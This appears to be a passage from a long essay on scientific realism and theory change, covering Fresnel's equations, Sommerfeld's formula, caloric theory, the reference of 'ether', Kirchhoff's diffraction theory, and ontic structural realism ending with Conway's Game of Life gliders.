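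The formulas fit Maxwell's field better than they fit an elastic solid. For the second polarisation, part of the ether's motion is at right angles to the surface, and Fresnel's solution makes this part jump at the boundary. In a real solid, that would mean gaps or overlaps. When George Green worked out in the late 1830s how light would reflect in a proper elastic solid, he recovered Fresnel's first formula but not exactly the second. Maxwell's theory allows the jump because an electric field can change suddenly at the surface of glass. This is good evidence for Worrall, since it suggests that Fresnel's success came from relations he had chosen partly for their own sake, rather than from the ether that was supposed to explain them.

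Maxwell believed in an ether all his life, and so did most of his followers until after Einstein's work of 1905. One of them was Hendrik Lorentz, who derived Fresnel's formulas from Maxwell's theory in 1875. Physicists therefore replaced Fresnel's elastic ether first with an electromagnetic ether and only later with a field that had no ether. This makes little difference to Worrall's argument, because the equations survived both changes.

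### When the old equations return only as a limit

Worrall acknowledged that this example is unusual, since equations rarely survive a revolution unchanged. Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, mentions one of the few other cases, Sadi Carnot's principle about the maximum efficiency of heat engines, which he developed within the caloric theory and engineers still use. More often, the old equations are only approximately right according to the new theory, whose equations approach them as some quantity becomes very small or very large.

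Newton's mechanics is the standard case. In Newton's theory, a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has momentum *mv*. In Einstein's, its momentum is *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 km/s, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, Einstein's value is about 1 + ½*v*²/*c*² times Newton's, a difference of 5 parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, Einstein's value is 2.3 times Newton's. Newton's equation is strictly false, but the error is too small to have been noticed in the motion of planets or cannonballs.

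Worrall argues that such cases still favour him. Physicists often follow what Heinz Post called the general correspondence principle, which requires an acceptable new theory to turn into the old one under the conditions in which the old one was well confirmed. Worrall points out that the principle concerns only the mathematics. Newton's equations are a limit of Einstein's, but a force acting instantly at a distance isn't a limit of curved space-time in any obvious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that showing what two theories' structures have in common is much more tractable than defining approximate truth for an ontology.

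As a structural realist, however, Worrall needs the equations to resemble each other in form as well as being numerically close. Two equations that fit the same observations have to be numerically close wherever scientists made those observations, even if they have nothing else in common, so an instrumentalist expects that closeness too. But taking a limit can change the form of a theory drastically. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, however large we make the speed of light, as long as it is finite. If we make it infinite, the disagreement disappears and there is one time for everybody.

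Votsis tries to deal with such jumps by counting what he calls essential features. A circle can be deformed into an ellipse, which still encloses an area and has no endpoints, but no longer has a point equally far from all of its edge. A circle deformed into a straight line loses all three features. Votsis treats a new structure as preserving an old one if at least some essential features survive. He adds that this is unlikely to happen by accident, since two structures picked at random would probably share none.

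But as Boyd observed, physicists look for new theories that contain the old laws as a limit, so we should expect some resemblance anyway. Votsis's standard is also quite permissive, because whether a theory meets it depends largely on which features we call essential. The surviving features would be better evidence if they were the ones that had produced the old theory's novel predictions.

### Sommerfeld's formula

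The hardest case for the structural realist may be one in which a formula survived perfectly. In 1916, Sommerfeld explained why some lines in the spectrum of hydrogen are really groups of lines very close together, which physicists call fine structure. He began with the orbits of Bohr's atom and made two changes. He allowed the orbits to be ellipses, and he applied special relativity to the electron, which moves fastest when it is nearest the nucleus. This makes the energy depend slightly on the shape of the orbit as well as its size:

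*E* = *mc*² / √(1 + α² / (*n* − *k* + √(*k*² − α²))²)

Here *m* is the mass of the electron, α is a constant equal to about 1/137, *n* is a whole number that fixes the size of the orbit, and *k* is a whole number from 1 to *n* that fixes its angular momentum and therefore its shape. For *n* = 2, the formula gives two energies that differ by about 0.000045 electronvolts, roughly one part in 75,000 of the electron's binding energy.

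Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum theory of the electron, published in 1928, has no orbits and gives the electron a spin, an angular momentum of its own that Sommerfeld knew nothing about. Yet when Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved Dirac's equation for hydrogen that year, they obtained Sommerfeld's formula with only *k* replaced by *j* + ½, where *j* measures the electron's total angular momentum, including its spin. Since *j* + ½ also runs through the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, the energies are exactly the same.

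There is good reason to think that Sommerfeld was lucky, although the survival of his equation without the orbits looks at first like what Worrall would predict. Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave behaviour and its spin. If we include the waves but not the spin, as Erwin Schrödinger did in his first attempt at a relativistic equation, the gap between the two energies at *n* = 2 comes out 8/3 times too large. Sommerfeld got the right answer because the effects of his two omissions cancel.

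A structural realist can reply that the theories share a good deal of structure. Both use an inverse-square attraction, the relativistic relation between energy and momentum, and angular momentum that comes in fixed steps. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the agreement comes from the symmetry of the problem rather than from chance. This is a reasonable explanation of why a theory without spin could get so close. But other parts of Sommerfeld's structure were wrong. For example, his theory excluded jumps between energy levels in which *k* stays the same, while Dirac's allows the corresponding jumps, and physicists observe the resulting spectral lines.

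Each step in Fresnel's derivation has a counterpart in Maxwell's theory, including the assumption that the ether is equally stiff in air and glass. Sommerfeld's final formula survives, but only some of the steps in his derivation do. So the survival of a formula is weak evidence that the theory behind it had the right structure. We also need to check whether the relations it was derived from survived.

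### Structure that did not survive

Plenty of structure does disappear. Fresnel's own theory, for example, treated the ether as an elastic solid, and the equations for such a solid include waves of compression as well as the sideways waves that he identified with light. Nobody ever found the compression waves, and Maxwell's theory has no place for them. The equations for them were just as mathematical as the ones that survived, so the difference between structure and nature can't fully explain why some parts of a theory last and others don't.

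Votsis replies by restricting the claim to "operative" structure, the structure responsible for a theory's real predictive and explanatory success. He uses this restriction to answer an example from Kyle Stanford. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann thought that different cells receive different parts of the hereditary material, and that each part directs the development of its own region of the body. Biologists gave up this claim about structure. Votsis argues that it never led to successful predictions, so the structural realist had no reason to believe it. The same answer works for compression waves in the ether.

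A new theory that failed to keep successful structure would be a more serious threat. Thomas Kuhn claimed that new theories can seldom do everything the old ones could, and philosophers call such a failure a Kuhn loss. In a common example, René Descartes's theory that a whirling fluid carries the planets around the Sun explained why they all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, but Newton's theory of gravity didn't. Votsis thinks the loss doesn't matter, because the whirling fluid was never well confirmed. Halley's comet and Neptune's moon Triton go the wrong way around, which they shouldn't do if a single fluid carries everything.

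The only well-confirmed example he finds comes from Hans Radder. Poiseuille's law says how much fluid flows through a tube each second:

*Q* = π*r*⁴*P* / 8η*L*

Here *r* is the radius of the tube, *L* its length, *P* the difference in pressure between its ends and η the viscosity of the fluid. If the radius doubles, sixteen times as much fluid flows through. The law accurately predicts blood flow, among other things. According to Radder, nobody can derive it from the quantum theory of fluids, so it has not carried over to the successor to classical physics. Votsis points out that scientists never stopped using it, and he amends his claim to say that successful structure may survive either in the new theory or on its own. This is a reasonable defence of the law, but it makes his position easier to satisfy, since scientists will go on using an accurate formula.

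Votsis also denies that survival is necessary or sufficient for truth. The idea that heat is the motion of particles goes back to antiquity, disappeared for centuries, and turned out to be right. The idea that a moving body needs a force to keep it moving survived for a very long time and is wrong. He concludes that survival is still a reliable guide to truth, because scientists tend to keep what does well in tests.

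This seems right, but it gives survival only a small role. If we trust Fresnel's equations because they passed tests, their survival confirms our judgement but is not the basis for it. Votsis's argument also does not show that *only* structure survives. The claims that there are atoms and that bacteria cause disease have passed many tests too, and these are claims about what exists.

### Sciences with few equations

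Most of Worrall's evidence comes from mathematical physics, but much of chemistry, biology and geology has few equations. If structure just means equations, Worrall's view gives realists little guidance about what to believe in these sciences.

The usual reply is that structure includes any pattern of relations. Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, kept more of phlogiston theory than its grouping of processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chemists who believed in phlogiston drew up tables of affinity, which recorded how readily substances combine, and one can reinterpret these tables in Lavoisier's terms. The tables contain no equations, but they put substances in an order that survived. Much the same could be said of family trees of species or the sequence of rock layers.

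So the view does extend beyond physics, but in these cases the relations survive together with the categories they relate, and Worrall counted those categories as part of the ontology that we shouldn't trust. Later chemists can keep a table of affinities only if they recognise the same substances. If "acid" and "metal" no longer marked out classes of things, the table would have nothing to order. A structuralist can say that the categories pick out *which* things stand in the relations without describing what those things are made of. This is plausible for phlogiston, since a chemist can sort metals from their powders without knowing what happens when they burn. But a structuralist who says this concedes that a good deal of ordinary classification survives along with the structure.

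### Whether structure and nature can be separated

The most fundamental objection, raised by Psillos, is that there is no clear line between a thing's structure and its nature. When physicists explain what something is, they describe its properties and the laws it obeys. Mass, for example, is what resists acceleration, to the degree that Newton's second law specifies. It is hard to see what someone who knew every law about mass would still not know about it. If a thing's nature is just more structure, then anyone who knows the structure of light knows something about its nature, and Fresnel was partly right about what light is.

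Psillos also argues that equations alone don't predict anything. To get the figure of 4% from Fresnel's formulas, one has to know that the square of *R* is the brightness of reflected light and that *n* is a property of the glass. To derive the formulas, Fresnel needed assumptions about energy and about what happens at a surface. The no-miracles argument supports whatever produced the prediction, which here includes claims with physical content. Fresnel held, as did Maxwell's successors, that light travels at a finite speed, carries energy that is conserved at a boundary, and oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel.

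The same equation often appears in unrelated places, which shows why interpretation matters. The angle of a pendulum (for small swings) and the charge in a simple electrical circuit both obey *x*″ = −ω²*x*, meaning that each accelerates back towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero. Poincaré thought that this likeness among periodic phenomena corresponds to "a profound reality". But a description that fits a pendulum and a circuit equally well leaves out a great deal about each. Physicists also like equations that they know how to solve, so some equations would recur even if the world had no deep unity. Stemeroff (2022), in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, asks how we are supposed to identify the structure in nature that a retained piece of mathematics describes.

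The structuralist can reply by saying exactly what he believes. In the late 1960s, the philosopher Grover Maxwell proposed that we state a theory's structure with its Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey. This sentence keeps the theory's words for observable things and replaces the words for unobservable ones with "there is something that". Votsis's *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories* (2004) gives one of Maxwell's examples, the claim that if a radium atom decays, there is a click in a Geiger counter. Its Ramsey sentence is roughly that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, there is a click in a Geiger counter. We still claim that there is such a property as being a radium atom and that it is connected with clicks, but we no longer claim to know what it is. Worrall later adopted this approach with Elie Zahar.

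Expressing a theory as a Ramsey sentence answers the complaint that no predictions follow from bare equations, because the Ramsey sentence keeps the theory's connections with observation. It also gives "structure" a clear meaning. But it faces Newman's objection that a claim about bare structure has almost no content beyond how many things there are.

Another reply doesn't appeal to the history of science. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can infer the structure of the external world from the structure of our perceptions, because differences in what we perceive must come from differences in the causes. If two patches look different in colour, something about the patches or the light differs, although it needn't resemble colour as we see it. Psillos calls this the "upward path" to structural realism, in contrast with the "downward path" that Poincaré and Worrall take from the survival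 of equations. Votsis defends the upward path against Psillos in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*. Russell's argument gives a principled reason for thinking that we can know only the structure of the external world. However, it doesn't help much with Fresnel, because it is about perception in general and can't identify which parts of a particular theory to believe.

*Beyond Structural Realism* (Mark Newman 2006) argues that every version of structural realism faces one of three problems. If the structuralist believes only in low-level equations about phenomena, he is an empiricist. If he adds enough physical interpretation to avoid this, he is an ordinary realist. If he makes the structure more abstract, his claim becomes trivial. The charge of empiricism has some force against Worrall's main example, because anyone with a lamp and a piece of glass can measure how much light reflects,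 and an empiricist like van Fraassen could accept a formula for that. (Mark Newman is not the Newman of Newman's objection.)

But besides brightness, the derivation requires an oscillating quantity with a direction and a sign, which nobody in the 1820s could observe, and conditions on that quantity at the surface of the glass. All of this survived, and van Fraassen would not ask us to believe any of it. So Worrall is right that a middle position exists in this case. Psillos seems right that this position isn't about mathematics alone, since the surviving relations include physical claims about energy and direction. Fresnel was wrong about the elastic solid that was supposed to make these claims true.

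## Selective realism: the parts that did the work survive

If Fresnel was right that light carries energy and oscillates at right angles to its path, a realist can believe in more than structure. Selective realism is the view that we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success, which can include entities and mechanisms as well as equations. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed it independently in the early 1990s. They argue that a discarded theory can be wrong about its most famous posit and still be right in the parts that produced its predictions.

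Kitcher separates a theory's "working posits", which are what the terms in its problem-solving procedures are meant to refer to, from its "presuppositional posits", which apparently have to exist if those procedures are to yield truths. He puts the ether in the second group because Fresnel's solutions work without it. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, objects that unless Kitcher can explain how a success supports some of a theory's existence claims and not others, "presuppositional" looks like a label for whatever scientists later gave up.

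Psillos starts instead from a particular success, such as the bright spot, and asks which assumptions produced it. A hypothesis *H* is indispensable to a prediction *P* if:

- *H*, together with the theory's other hypotheses and some auxiliary assumptions, implies *P*
- the other hypotheses and auxiliary assumptions don't imply *P* by themselves
- no other available hypothesis that is consistent with them can replace *H* without loss.

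A replacement hypothesis must have some independent motivation, since anyone can construct one that yields *P* by writing *P* into it. Newton claimed that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest, but his predictions about the planets did not need this claim. They would be the same if the centre of mass were moving at a constant velocity, so their success gives us no reason to believe that it is at rest.

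### Heat without a fluid

The caloric theory of heat is a good test case because it made correct predictions even though caloric doesn't exist. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes caloric as an elastic fluid that flows from warmer bodies to colder ones and whose total amount never changes. Its particles repel each other and attract ordinary matter. In *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994), Psillos argued that the theory's successes in three areas didn't depend on heat being a substance.

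The first area is calorimetry, the measurement of heat. In the 1780s Lavoisier and Laplace packed ice around hot bodies and weighed the meltwater. A kilogram of water cooling from 80 °C to freezing melts about a kilogram of ice, so the meltwater measures the heat a body gives off. This works only if the ice gains as much heat as the body loses, which they took for granted, as Oliveira (2018) notes in *Elementary Concepts and Fundamental Laws of the Theory of Heat*. An indestructible fluid would explain this equality, but so would the conservation of energy, provided that hardly any of the energy goes into mechanical work. In their joint memoir, Lavoisier and Laplace declined to choose between heat as a fluid and heat as motion, since the two gave the same results for simple mixing.

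The second is the speed of sound. Newton had derived it as √(*E*/ρ), where ρ is the density of air and *E* is its elasticity, or resistance to compression. According to *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, Newton's later figure was 979 feet per second, which he knew was too low because experiments by John Flamsteed and Edmund Halley had found about 1,142. He made up part of the difference by supposing that air particles are a tenth as wide as the distance between them and that sound crosses them instantly. The demand for novel predictions is meant to exclude this sort of adjustment.

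Newton had in effect assumed that air stays at the same temperature as sound passes through it. Laplace realised that sound compresses air too quickly for heat to escape, so the squeezed air warms up and pushes back harder. This multiplies *E* by γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm a gas by one degree at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. For air, γ is about 1.4, which raises Newton's figure by 18% to about 1,158 feet per second. The result counts as novel even though people already knew the speed of sound, because physicists can measure γ by heating and compressing gases.

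Laplace explained the warming by caloric. He thought that compressing air forced caloric from a latent state, which doesn't affect a thermometer, into a sensible state, which does. Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, judged that Laplace's hypothesis about gases rested entirely on heat being a material substance and contradicted any theory of heat as vibration. He may be right about the hypothesis, but the correction to Newton requires only that compression warms air and that the heat has no time to escape.

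Carnot's analysis of heat engines, published in 1824, is harder for Psillos. Carnot compared caloric to the water that turns a mill wheel. It does work as it falls from a hot body to a cold one, and none of it is used up. He argued that no engine is more efficient than a reversible one, which can also run backwards and use work to carry heat back up. If a reversible engine takes heat *Q* from the boiler and delivers work *W*, a better engine would deliver *W* + *w* from the same heat. *W* could then drive the reversible engine backwards, which would return all the caloric to the boiler and leave *w* over. The result would be perpetual motion.

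The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes that the cold body receives all the heat that the hot one gave up. The reversible engine delivers only *Q* − *W* to the cold body, because the rest has become work. With this corrected, the combined machine takes heat *w* from the cold body and turns all of it into work. This doesn't violate the conservation of energy, so we need the second law of thermodynamics to rule it out. *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (Mendoza, 1961) reports that standard histories credit Carnot with that law, but Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson stated it properly only around 1850.

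So Psillos is right that none of these derivations needed heat to be a substance. But Carnot's argument did need the total amount of heat to stay the same, and in an engine it doesn't. A realist can call the assumption approximately true, since the steam engines of the time turned only a few per cent of their heat into work. Still, physicists replaced it with a law of the same form about energy. Votsis and Schurz, who looked at two of the caloric theory's successes, concluded that the case favours structural realism.

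### What "ether" referred to

Psillos can't dismiss the ether in the same way, because he grants that physicists needed something to carry light waves and hold their energy in transit. He argues instead, as Hardin and Rosenberg had, that "ether" referred to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field.

Psillos thinks that the causal theory of reference makes it too easy for a term to refer, so he requires that the cause also fit the term's "core causal description", the properties something must have to play the role the theory gives it. "Phlogiston" still refers to nothing, because its core description includes being released in burning. The ether had to sustain waves and store their energy. The electromagnetic field does both, so on his account "ether" refers to the field.

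On this account, the elastic solids of Green and others were models that physicists built by analogy to explore something whose make-up they didn't know. They also studied it with Lagrange's general equations of motion, which they could apply without knowing what it consisted of. Psillos points out that those equations and the conservation of energy carried over into electromagnetism, while most of the models did not.

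Kitcher allows a word's reference to vary from one use to the next. Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas that made his breathing feel light and easy, but to nothing when he relied on the theory's description of phlogiston. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, replies that this secures reference only for the uses that didn't depend on the theory being right, and the theory is what realists want us to believe.

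He objects that Maxwell's explicit view of what the ether had to be conflicts with Psillos's. At the end of his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), Maxwell argued that energy passing from one body to another must exist in some medium or substance, and he thought nothing immaterial could do the ether's job. If Psillos's core description is right, then Maxwell, the leading expert, was wrong about what was essential to the ether, and present physicists may be equally wrong about which properties of a field or an electron are essential.

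Some of this dispute is about words. Myrvold (2019), in *— It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this;*, observes that keeping a term can hide a radical change of theory, and dropping one can hide continuity. If physicists had kept calling the electromagnetic field "ether", the ether might never have appeared on Laudan's list, but Fresnel's beliefs about it would have been no more accurate.

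### The charge of hindsight

Stanford mainly objects that selective realists identify the parts of a theory that produced its success only in hindsight. They use present science to decide both what an old theory got right and what made it succeed, so we should expect the two answers to agree. The method also gives us no guidance about present theories, since we haven't seen their successors. Stanford therefore asks for criteria that scientists could have applied at the time.

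Psillos answers that scientists made these distinctions themselves. He says Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot believed the claims their derivations relied on and were wary of the claim that heat is a fluid. The caution in Lavoisier and Laplace's memoir supports him. But Stanford quotes Lavoisier in 1785 saying that one can hardly think about the phenomena of heat without admitting a special fluid. Cañas has since compared the rival readings of Lavoisier and of Joseph Black, who introduced latent heat, and argues that the dispute depends on standards for judging historical reconstructions. At the very least, Lavoisier's attitude wasn't clear enough to serve as a reliable guide.

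Weismann is a clearer case of a scientist misjudging what his theory needed. He insisted that cells could develop differently only if the hereditary material was divided among them. In fact, nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. Maxwell and Weismann both concluded that there was no alternative because they couldn't think of one. Stanford's argument from unconceived theories would lead us to expect this mistake.

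Psillos's second answer, from 2009, is that a theory's success doesn't depend on what later replaces it, so we can look for the sources of that success without knowing the replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. In Newton's theory, the pulls of the other planets account for 531 seconds of arc per century of this turning. Einstein could identify the law of attraction as the source of this success without relying on his own theory, and he required his theory to yield that law as a limiting case.

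This is a good example of a working part that physicists identified in advance, but that part was an equation together with the claim that planets affect each other's orbits. The calculation couldn't show whether gravity was a force acting at a distance, because curved space-time gives almost the same orbits. So physicists knew some version of the law had to survive, but not how much of Newton's account of gravity would survive with it.

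### Criteria for use in advance

Timothy Lyons objected in 2006 to the third clause of Psillos's test. He argued that a hypothesis can help to produce a prediction whether or not anyone has an alternative to it. The clause also doesn't specify *when* the alternative must be available. In 1824 Carnot had no developed substitute for the conservation of heat, but Clausius had one by 1850. Lyons would credit every posit that scientists actually used. That rule is easy to apply in advance, but Carnot's readers would have had to believe that heat is conserved in an engine if they had followed it.

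Peter Vickers (2017) and Mario Alai (2021) replaced the clause with a better one, which says that a derivation gives no reason to believe a hypothesis that contributes only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. For example, "heat is an indestructible fluid" implies "the total heat stays the same when bodies mix", and calorimetry uses only the weaker claim. Scientists can apply this test to a current theory because it doesn't refer to a successor theory.

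However, the test works only if someone thinks of the weaker claim and sees that it is enough. Maxwell could have claimed only that *something* between the bodies holds the energy, but he considered whether it had to be material and concluded that it did. The test would have given the right answer only to a physicist who could already conceive of energy without a material carrier.

It is also unclear how far realists should weaken a claim. Vickers worries that a prediction may need only the mathematical structure of the weaker claim, in which case selective realism becomes structural realism. Alai denies that every hypothesis can be replaced by its Ramsey sentence. Vickers also separates answering the pessimist from telling realists what to believe. To answer the pessimist, a realist only has to show that a particular false assumption wasn't needed. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't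 provide the guidance Stanford asked for.

Trusting only a theory's equations doesn't meet the request either. Stanford's example is Francis Galton's law of ancestral inheritance, under which a person's parents contribute half of the inherited material, the grandparents a quarter, and so on. Geneticists can now derive the same averages for continuously varying traits in a freely breeding population, but they don't treat the series as a basic fact about inheritance. Someone who trusted Galton's equation in 1897 would have been right about those averages but wrong about the structure behind them.

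### Predictions from assumptions now rejected

Lyons and Vickers collected cases in which a novel prediction seems to have depended on a posit that is now rejected. In 1609 Johannes Kepler predicted that the Sun rotates, because he thought a force turning with the Sun swept the planets around. Astronomers soon confirmed the rotation from the movement of sunspots, but there is no such force. The Titius–Bode law gives the distances of the planets as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It implied a planet at 19.6 before William Herschel found Uranus at 19.2, but it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1.

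Neither example is very damaging. Kepler could easily have been right by luck, since the Sun either rotates noticeably or doesn't, and the Titius–Bode law is a numerical pattern with no mechanism behind it. Dirac's prediction of the positron is more impressive. He supposed that electrons with negative energy fill all of space and that a gap among them would behave like a positively charged particle. Physicists found the particle in 1932 and later gave up the sea of electrons. A selective realist can say that Dirac's equation produced the prediction, much as Vickers (2020), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge*, appeals to continuity of structure to explain Sommerfeld's formula. But Dirac needed the sea to make sense of his equation.

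More recently, critics have offered counterexamples to the Vickers–Alai test itself. Dana Tulodziecki, for instance, argues that it can't account for the nineteenth-century miasma theory, which held that bad air caused disease.

### Kirchhoff's diffraction theory

The most instructive case is the theory of diffraction that Gustav Kirchhoff published in 1882. Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, call it the strongest single historical example against realism. Kirchhoff wanted to calculate how light spreads after it passes through a hole in a screen. He used a theorem about waves: if we know the amplitude *U* and its rate of change across a closed surface, ∂*U*/∂*n*, everywhere on that surface, we can calculate the amplitude at any point P inside it:

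*U*(P) = (1/4π) ∮ [*U* ∂/∂*n*(exp(*iks*)/*s*) − (exp(*iks*)/*s*) ∂*U*/∂*n*] d*S*

Here *s* is the distance from P to the surface, and *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength λ. Kirchhoff's surface runs across the hole, along the back of the screen and around a distant arc behind P. He made three assumptions:

- In the hole, *U* and ∂*U*/∂*n* are what they would be if there were no screen.
- On the back of the screen, both are zero.
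- The distant arc contributes nothing.

That leaves only the hole. If the light arrives head-on from a source of strength *A*, the result is

*U*(P) = −(*iA*/2λ) ∬ (exp(*ik*(*r* + *s*))/*rs*) (1 + cos χ) d*S*

where *r* is the distance from the source to a point in the hole, *s* is the distance from there to P, and χ is the angle through which the light turns. In effect, each point in the hole sends out a wave, and the waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on how far they have travelled. For a slit ten wavelengths wide, the formula puts the first dark band about 5.7 degrees from the centre. It is extremely accurate when the hole is at least several wavelengths wide and P isn't too close, and physicists still use it.

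Kirchhoff's assumptions are inconsistent. If a wave and its rate of change are both zero on a patch of the screen, the wave must be zero everywhere, so no light could come through the hole. There is also reason to doubt that each assumption is nearly true. In 1966 E.W. Marchand and Emil Wolf derived exactly the same formula from consistent assumptions that are quite different from Kirchhoff's. They added a wave scattered from the edge of the hole, which makes the amplitude rise and fall across the hole. Maxwell's equations similarly show that when light passes through a slit in an ideal metal screen with its electric field pointing along the slit, the amplitude rises and falls from one side to the other, whereas Kirchhoff had assumed that it was constant.

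The physicist Geoffrey Brooker explained why this large error has so little effect. The ripple is close to a sine wave that repeats once per wavelength. Light that leaves the slit at an angle θ comes from the part of the field that repeats every λ/sin θ, so the ripple mainly corresponds to light travelling along the screen, at 90 degrees. In a slit ten wavelengths wide, a hypothetical ripple of 30% of the average amplitude would change the amplitude straight ahead by at most about 1%.

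A realist could question whether the prediction was novel. Fresnel's theory had been giving very similar results for over sixty years, so Kirchhoff knew roughly what a good formula should look like. Saatsi and Vickers answer that he had plausible physical reasons for his assumptions and wasn't trying them out until one worked. Still, the case would be stronger if he had predicted something unfamiliar.

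Realists can also use the Vickers–Alai test to answer the Kirchhoff case. Kirchhoff's first assumption implies the weaker claim that the field in the hole matches the undisturbed wave if we ignore ripples as short as a wavelength. This claim is approximately true, and it is enough for the diffraction pattern. But nobody in 1882 had any reason to single it out. Kirchhoff would naturally have taken his success as evidence for the false conclusion that the whole field was nearly undisturbed.

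This doesn't help structural realists much, because Kirchhoff was wrong about the wave's values, not about what the wave was made of. Saatsi and Vickers conclude that realists must give up the claim that truth explains *every* novel success, though they don't think the claim fails in general. It is a peculiarity of diffraction that very different fields in a hole can produce nearly the same pattern, and there is no sign that the evidence for atoms or genes has a similar weakness. This is reasonable, but physicists discovered the weakness in diffraction only by studying the correct theory.

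### What an improving learner keeps

The same reasoning applies to any learner that revises its model to make better predictions. Its predictions would get worse if it lost whatever made them correct, so it will tend to keep that in some form, including some of its categories. Physicists who gave up caloric still distinguished latent heat from heat that raises the temperature, and a child who learns that whales aren't fish still has a use for the category "whale".

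But perhaps no one can tell in advance which categories will last. Lavoisier listed both caloric and oxygen as chemical elements, and only oxygen is still considered one. We may not be able to tell by inspecting the learner's reasoning either, since even Maxwell misjudged what his own theory needed. And if all the learner's evidence comes from far behind the slit, it may never discover that its picture of the light inside the slit is wrong.

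C.L. Andrews, who studied diffraction close to a hole in the 1940s, wrote that the virtue of Kirchhoff's theory lay in "its correct predictions and not in its false assumptions". Varied tests should help expose false assumptions, because an error that makes no difference to one kind of measurement will often show up in another. We therefore have more reason to expect a category to last if many unrelated predictions depend on it. But this is only a matter of degree, since physicists had also used the ether to explain a wide range of phenomena.

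## Entities as patterns at a scale

Physicists explained so much with an ether that doesn't exist that perhaps realists have the wrong idea of what it is for an entity to exist. Ontic structural realists think they do. They treat structure as fundamental and objects as secondary or absent. James Ladyman proposed the view in 1998 and developed it with Steven French, and later with Don Ross in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007).

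Ladyman doubted that Worrall's more modest view, on which we know the structure of unobservable things but not their nature, helps much with theory change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theory's Ramsey sentence picks out exactly the same entities as the theory itself, without naming them. Leaving out the names therefore doesn't help if the problem is that later theories keep abandoning these entities.

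Ladyman thinks theories get "modal structure" right, meaning the relations that determine what would happen under different conditions as well as what does happen. Newton explained that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because of how the Earth's pull affects the Moon's spin. Physicists have replaced his gravitational force with curved space-time, but they keep this explanation and what it implies about how the Moon would behave if it spun faster.

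### Particles without identities

Quantum physics supplies an argument that doesn't depend on the history of science. The two electrons in an ordinary helium atom have the same distribution in space, and their spins are in the state

(↑↓ − ↓↑) / √2

where ↑↓ means that the first electron's spin points up and the second's points down. Whatever direction we measure in, the spins are opposite, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own. If we swap the two electrons, only the overall sign changes, and this affects no prediction. So the electrons seem to share all their properties, including their relations to other things. In 1988 French and Michael Redhead drew a dilemma from such cases. Either quantum particles aren't individuals, or each has an identity over and above its properties that no experiment could detect.

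Counting the ways particles can be arranged leaves open whether they are individuals. Two coins can lie in two boxes in four ways, but two photons have only three arrangements, because swapping a photon on the left with one on the right doesn't produce a new arrangement. This suggests that photons aren't individuals. But someone who thinks they are can say that there is a fourth state that photons never enter, and the predictions will be the same. Ladyman concludes that realists should believe in the structure that both descriptions share, and not in the objects, since physics doesn't settle whether they are individuals.

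Anjan Chakravartty objects that we could raise the same question about everyday objects, and nobody gives those up. Simon Saunders denies that physics leaves the question open. He argues that each electron has a spin opposite to the other's, and nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two electrons. Critics reply that a relation can't explain why there are two things, since the relation can hold only if there are already two. Saunders seems to show that there are two electrons, but not that there is a fact about which is which. In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of a field, and most states of the field don't contain a definite number of them. This counts heavily against picturing electrons as tiny billiard balls, but the field might still be an object with properties of its own.

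The best-known objection to ontic structural realism is that relations need things to relate. Nobody can be taller unless there is someone to be taller than. One reply is that the related things always turn out to be structures of relations themselves, with no bottom level. Physics hasn't ruled this out, but there is little evidence that the levels never end. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam give a better reply. They argue that objects exist but have no properties beyond their relations, so neither objects nor relations are more fundamental. This answers the objection by giving up the claim that there are no objects.

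Van Fraassen raises a further problem. If structure is all there is, it's unclear what makes the physical world different from a piece of mathematics. Hamlin (2025), in *The universal theory of structure*, accepts that there is no difference and identifies the universe with a mathematical structure, as the physicist Max Tegmark had. That is a lot to accept, because on Hamlin's view every structure that a coherent mathematical theory describes exists too. But we can set this problem aside when we think about theory change, because there we need only the more modest idea that many of the entities in science are patterns in something else.

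### Gliders

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) introduced this idea to defend the reality of beliefs. Knowing that someone believes it is raining lets us predict, without tracking her neurons, that she will take an umbrella. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if it allows a description that is shorter or takes less computation and still predicts what happens.

His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next tick. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. *The Existence of Software* points out that only the glider moves, while the cells stay put. After eight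 ticks, it consists of entirely different cells.

Suppose a single glider is crossing a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and we want to know where it will be in 400 ticks. To track every cell, we need a million on-or-off values and have to update each one 400 times by checking its eight neighbours, which makes 3.2 billion checks. To track the glider, we need its two coordinates, its direction and its stage in the four-tick cycle, which take 24 bits. We then divide 400 by 4 and move the glider 100 cells along its diagonal.

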